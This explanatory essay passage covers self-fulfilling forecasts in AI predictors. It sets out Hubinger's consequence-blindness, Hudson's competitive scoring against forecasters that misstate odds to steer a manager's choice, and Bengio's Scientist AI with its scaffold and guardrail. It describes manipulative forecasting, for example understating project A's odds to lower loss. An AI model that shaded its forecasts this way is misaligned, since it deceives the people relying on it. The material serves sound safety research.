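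Ideally, a predictor would never consider how its forecasts affect their own chances of coming true. Hubinger and colleagues call this "consequence-blindness" and admit that it is hard to define. A forecast can affect its own accuracy by influencing its readers, other AIs that anticipate it, and the questions people ask next. Hubinger and colleagues don't know whether ordinary training would produce a predictor that ignores all of these effects. A counterfactual oracle at least gets no reward for using its influence, whereas conditioning a model on an assumption works only if the model has learned to interpret that assumption as its users intend.

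### Scoring forecasters against each other

A forecast often influences events because someone uses it to choose an action. The decision-maker could ask for a separate forecast for each action, so that each forecast takes the action as given. But this gives the forecaster another way to influence the result. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) illustrates this with an example from Othman and Sandholm. Suppose a manager must choose between project A, which succeeds half the time, and project B, which succeeds a quarter of the time. If the forecaster is honest about both, the manager chooses A and the forecaster's expected log loss is 0.693. If the forecaster is honest about B but says A has only a 20% chance, the manager chooses B and the expected loss falls to 0.562. Nobody can check the forecast for A, because the manager didn't choose it.

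Hudson's remedy is to ask at least two forecasters and pay each of them for doing better than the others. If the manager chooses a more predictable project, every forecaster's loss falls, so nobody gains an advantage. Suppose there are two forecasters, and for each project the manager believes the more favorable forecast:

| Forecasts for A | Project chosen | First forecaster's loss | Second forecaster's loss | First forecaster's advantage |
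|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both say 50% | A | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| First says 20%, second says 50% | A | 0.916 | 0.693 | −0.223 |
| Both say 20% | B | 0.562 | 0.562 | 0 |

If only one forecaster lies about A, that forecaster loses. If both lie, either can get ahead by 0.223 by telling the truth. Hudson proves that, under this arrangement, the manager takes the best action in every equilibrium and all the forecasters are honest about that action. Hudson also proves that no other kind of scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike achieves this, and concludes that such an incentive for honesty is unlikely to arise by accident.

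Comparing forecasters doesn't always remove the reward for influence. Population-based training also compares learners, but in Krueger and colleagues' experiments it led learners to use their influence, because each had its own environment to improve. Hudson's forecasters all predict the same outcome, so one that makes the outcome easier to predict helps its rivals as much as itself.

Hudson tested the idea on neural networks in a simulation with eight possible actions and eight outcomes, and deliberately had the training algorithm account for each forecast's effect on the user's choice. Ordinary training produced networks that were more accurate about the actions users took but less accurate about actions in general, and the benefit to users soon stopped growing. With competitive scoring, both accuracy and the benefit to users kept rising. Competitive scoring could also retrain a network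 that was already manipulative. This worked faster than removing the influence from training when the competitors were two slightly different versions of the same network.

The proofs assume that all the forecasters know the true odds, and Hudson says that relaxing this assumption is the main theoretical work left to do. The forecasters also have only a weak incentive to be honest about actions that the manager rejects, unless the manager sometimes chooses at random. The list of actions has to be detailed. In Hudson's example, a professor asks which restaurant to go to but not what to order. A forecaster could still affect the meal by predicting a disappointing lunch, so that the professor orders something cheap. Nobody could list all the possible reactions to a forecast that millions of people read.

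### Scientist AI

In 2025, Bengio and several colleagues proposed "Scientist AI", a system that would explain and predict the world without goals of its own. Their 2026 paper describes how they would train its central part, the Predictor, to match the Bayesian posterior, which is the set of probabilities that follow from a broad prior and a fixed set of records. The records keep measurements separate from claims. If a website states that the Earth is flat, the records include only the fact that the website stated this, and the Predictor has to infer how likely the claim is to be true and why someone made it.

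The most important rule for influence is that training must be "consequence-invariant", meaning that no part of it may reward, rank or select a version of the Predictor because of what happens when people use its answers. This forbids both reinforcement learning on later events and choosing between saved versions by their accuracy with live users. The results of past forecasts can enter a later set of records, but only as ordinary data. *AI Safety* (2026) describes this rule as one that distinguishes the design from current frontier models.

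The Predictor can still forecast the effects of its own forecasts. A user can ask how likely an event y would be, given some context x, if the system announced a probability q. Bengio and colleagues want the system to announce a number that stays correct once this effect is included:

q = Q(y | x, the system announces q)

where Q is the Predictor's answer. The Predictor doesn't choose which number to announce. A separate program called the scaffold does, using criteria that people have written down and can audit. At the bakery with a threshold, both 0.5 and 0.95 satisfy the equation. If the scaffold broke the tie by the lowest expected log loss, it would announce 0.95 and cause the rush, so a badly chosen criterion could bring the dark room problem back. Bengio and colleagues suggest that the scaffold could prefer the forecast with the lower predicted chance of a harm that the designers have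 specified.

So the scaffold may have a preference, as an animal does, but people can read the program that contains it, and the equation limits its effect. When the chance of a bank run was 0.1 + 0.5q, an AI that preferred the bank's survival announced 0. A scaffold with the same preference would have to announce 0.2, the only forecast that satisfies the equation. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) agrees that the choice between several self-consistent forecasts arises in the scaffold and not in the Predictor. It proposes making that choice without any discretion, by using an oracle that answers with a set.

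Sometimes no number satisfies the equation, as with the heart patient. Bengio and colleagues say that the scaffold can then announce a forecast that comes close, but which forecast is closest depends on how the scaffold measures the gap. Announcing 30% leads to treatment and a true risk of 20%, while announcing 29.9% leads to no treatment and a true risk of 40%. Measured in percentage points, 30% is the better forecast, with a gap of 10 compared with 10.1. Measured by the divergence between the true and announced probabilities, 29.9% is better, with 0.023 compared with 0.026. Unless the scaffold also had an explicit rule about harm, whether the patient gets the drug would depend on a measure that nobody chose with patients in mind.

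The scaffold also has a guardrail that withholds a forecast if the Predictor estimates that announcing it, instead of staying silent, would raise the odds of the specified harm by more than a set amount. Bengio and colleagues note that this assumes silence is safe, which may not be true. For example, if a newspaper publishes a forecast for every bank except those where a forecast would cause alarm, a missing forecast is itself alarming. The guardrail counts only the harm that a forecast adds compared with silence, so it would not count the alarm that silence causes.

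Bengio and colleagues also define consequence-invariance mathematically as a kind of symmetry. Their example is a point that moves one step left or right at a time. Any forecast between 25% and 75% that the next step will be to the right makes itself true. A predictor with the symmetry has to give mirror-image answers to mirror-image questions. It therefore can't steer the point from both sides towards a place five steps to the right of zero, because it would have to steer it equally strongly towards the place five steps to the left. But they acknowledge that it could still steer the point towards zero.

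This gap matters for the dark room problem because a forecaster that gains from predictability gains equally from any futures that are equally predictable. Always forecasting a 75% chance of a step to the right has an expected log loss of 0.562, and so does always forecasting a 25% chance, compared with 0.693 for forecasting 50%. A score based on this loss would treat left and right alike, so the symmetry doesn't rule out such a score in this example. The plainer rule does, because the score depends on what the forecasts cause. Bengio and colleagues leave the exact relationship between the symmetry and the rule to future work.

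They argue that training under their rules is unlikely to produce a dangerous Predictor by chance. They bound that probability by the product of two numbers: the largest share of dangerous Predictors, before training, among those with similar losses, and the largest factor by which training could multiply that share. They expect the product to be small because serious harm would take many coordinated errors. For example, to let a chatbot harm 100 users, the guardrail might have to wrongly approve 100 messages to each of them. If each error had a 1% chance and the errors were independent, the probability would be 10 to the power −20,000.

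They offer this figure only as an illustration, and their theorem doesn't assume independence. But the figure is so small because it does assume independence. A single mistaken belief, such as that flattery is harmless, could make the guardrail approve all 10,000 messages, and that belief might be no less likely than any other mistake. Nobody can directly compute either number in the bound, and the argument doesn't cover harm from honest mistakes.

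Bengio and colleagues have specified what the Predictor must do but have not yet built it. They give requirements for turning raw text into suitable records but no finished method, and they say the Predictor shouldn't start from an existing language model. A company would also find the rule against selection hard to keep, since retiring the versions that customers like least would break it.
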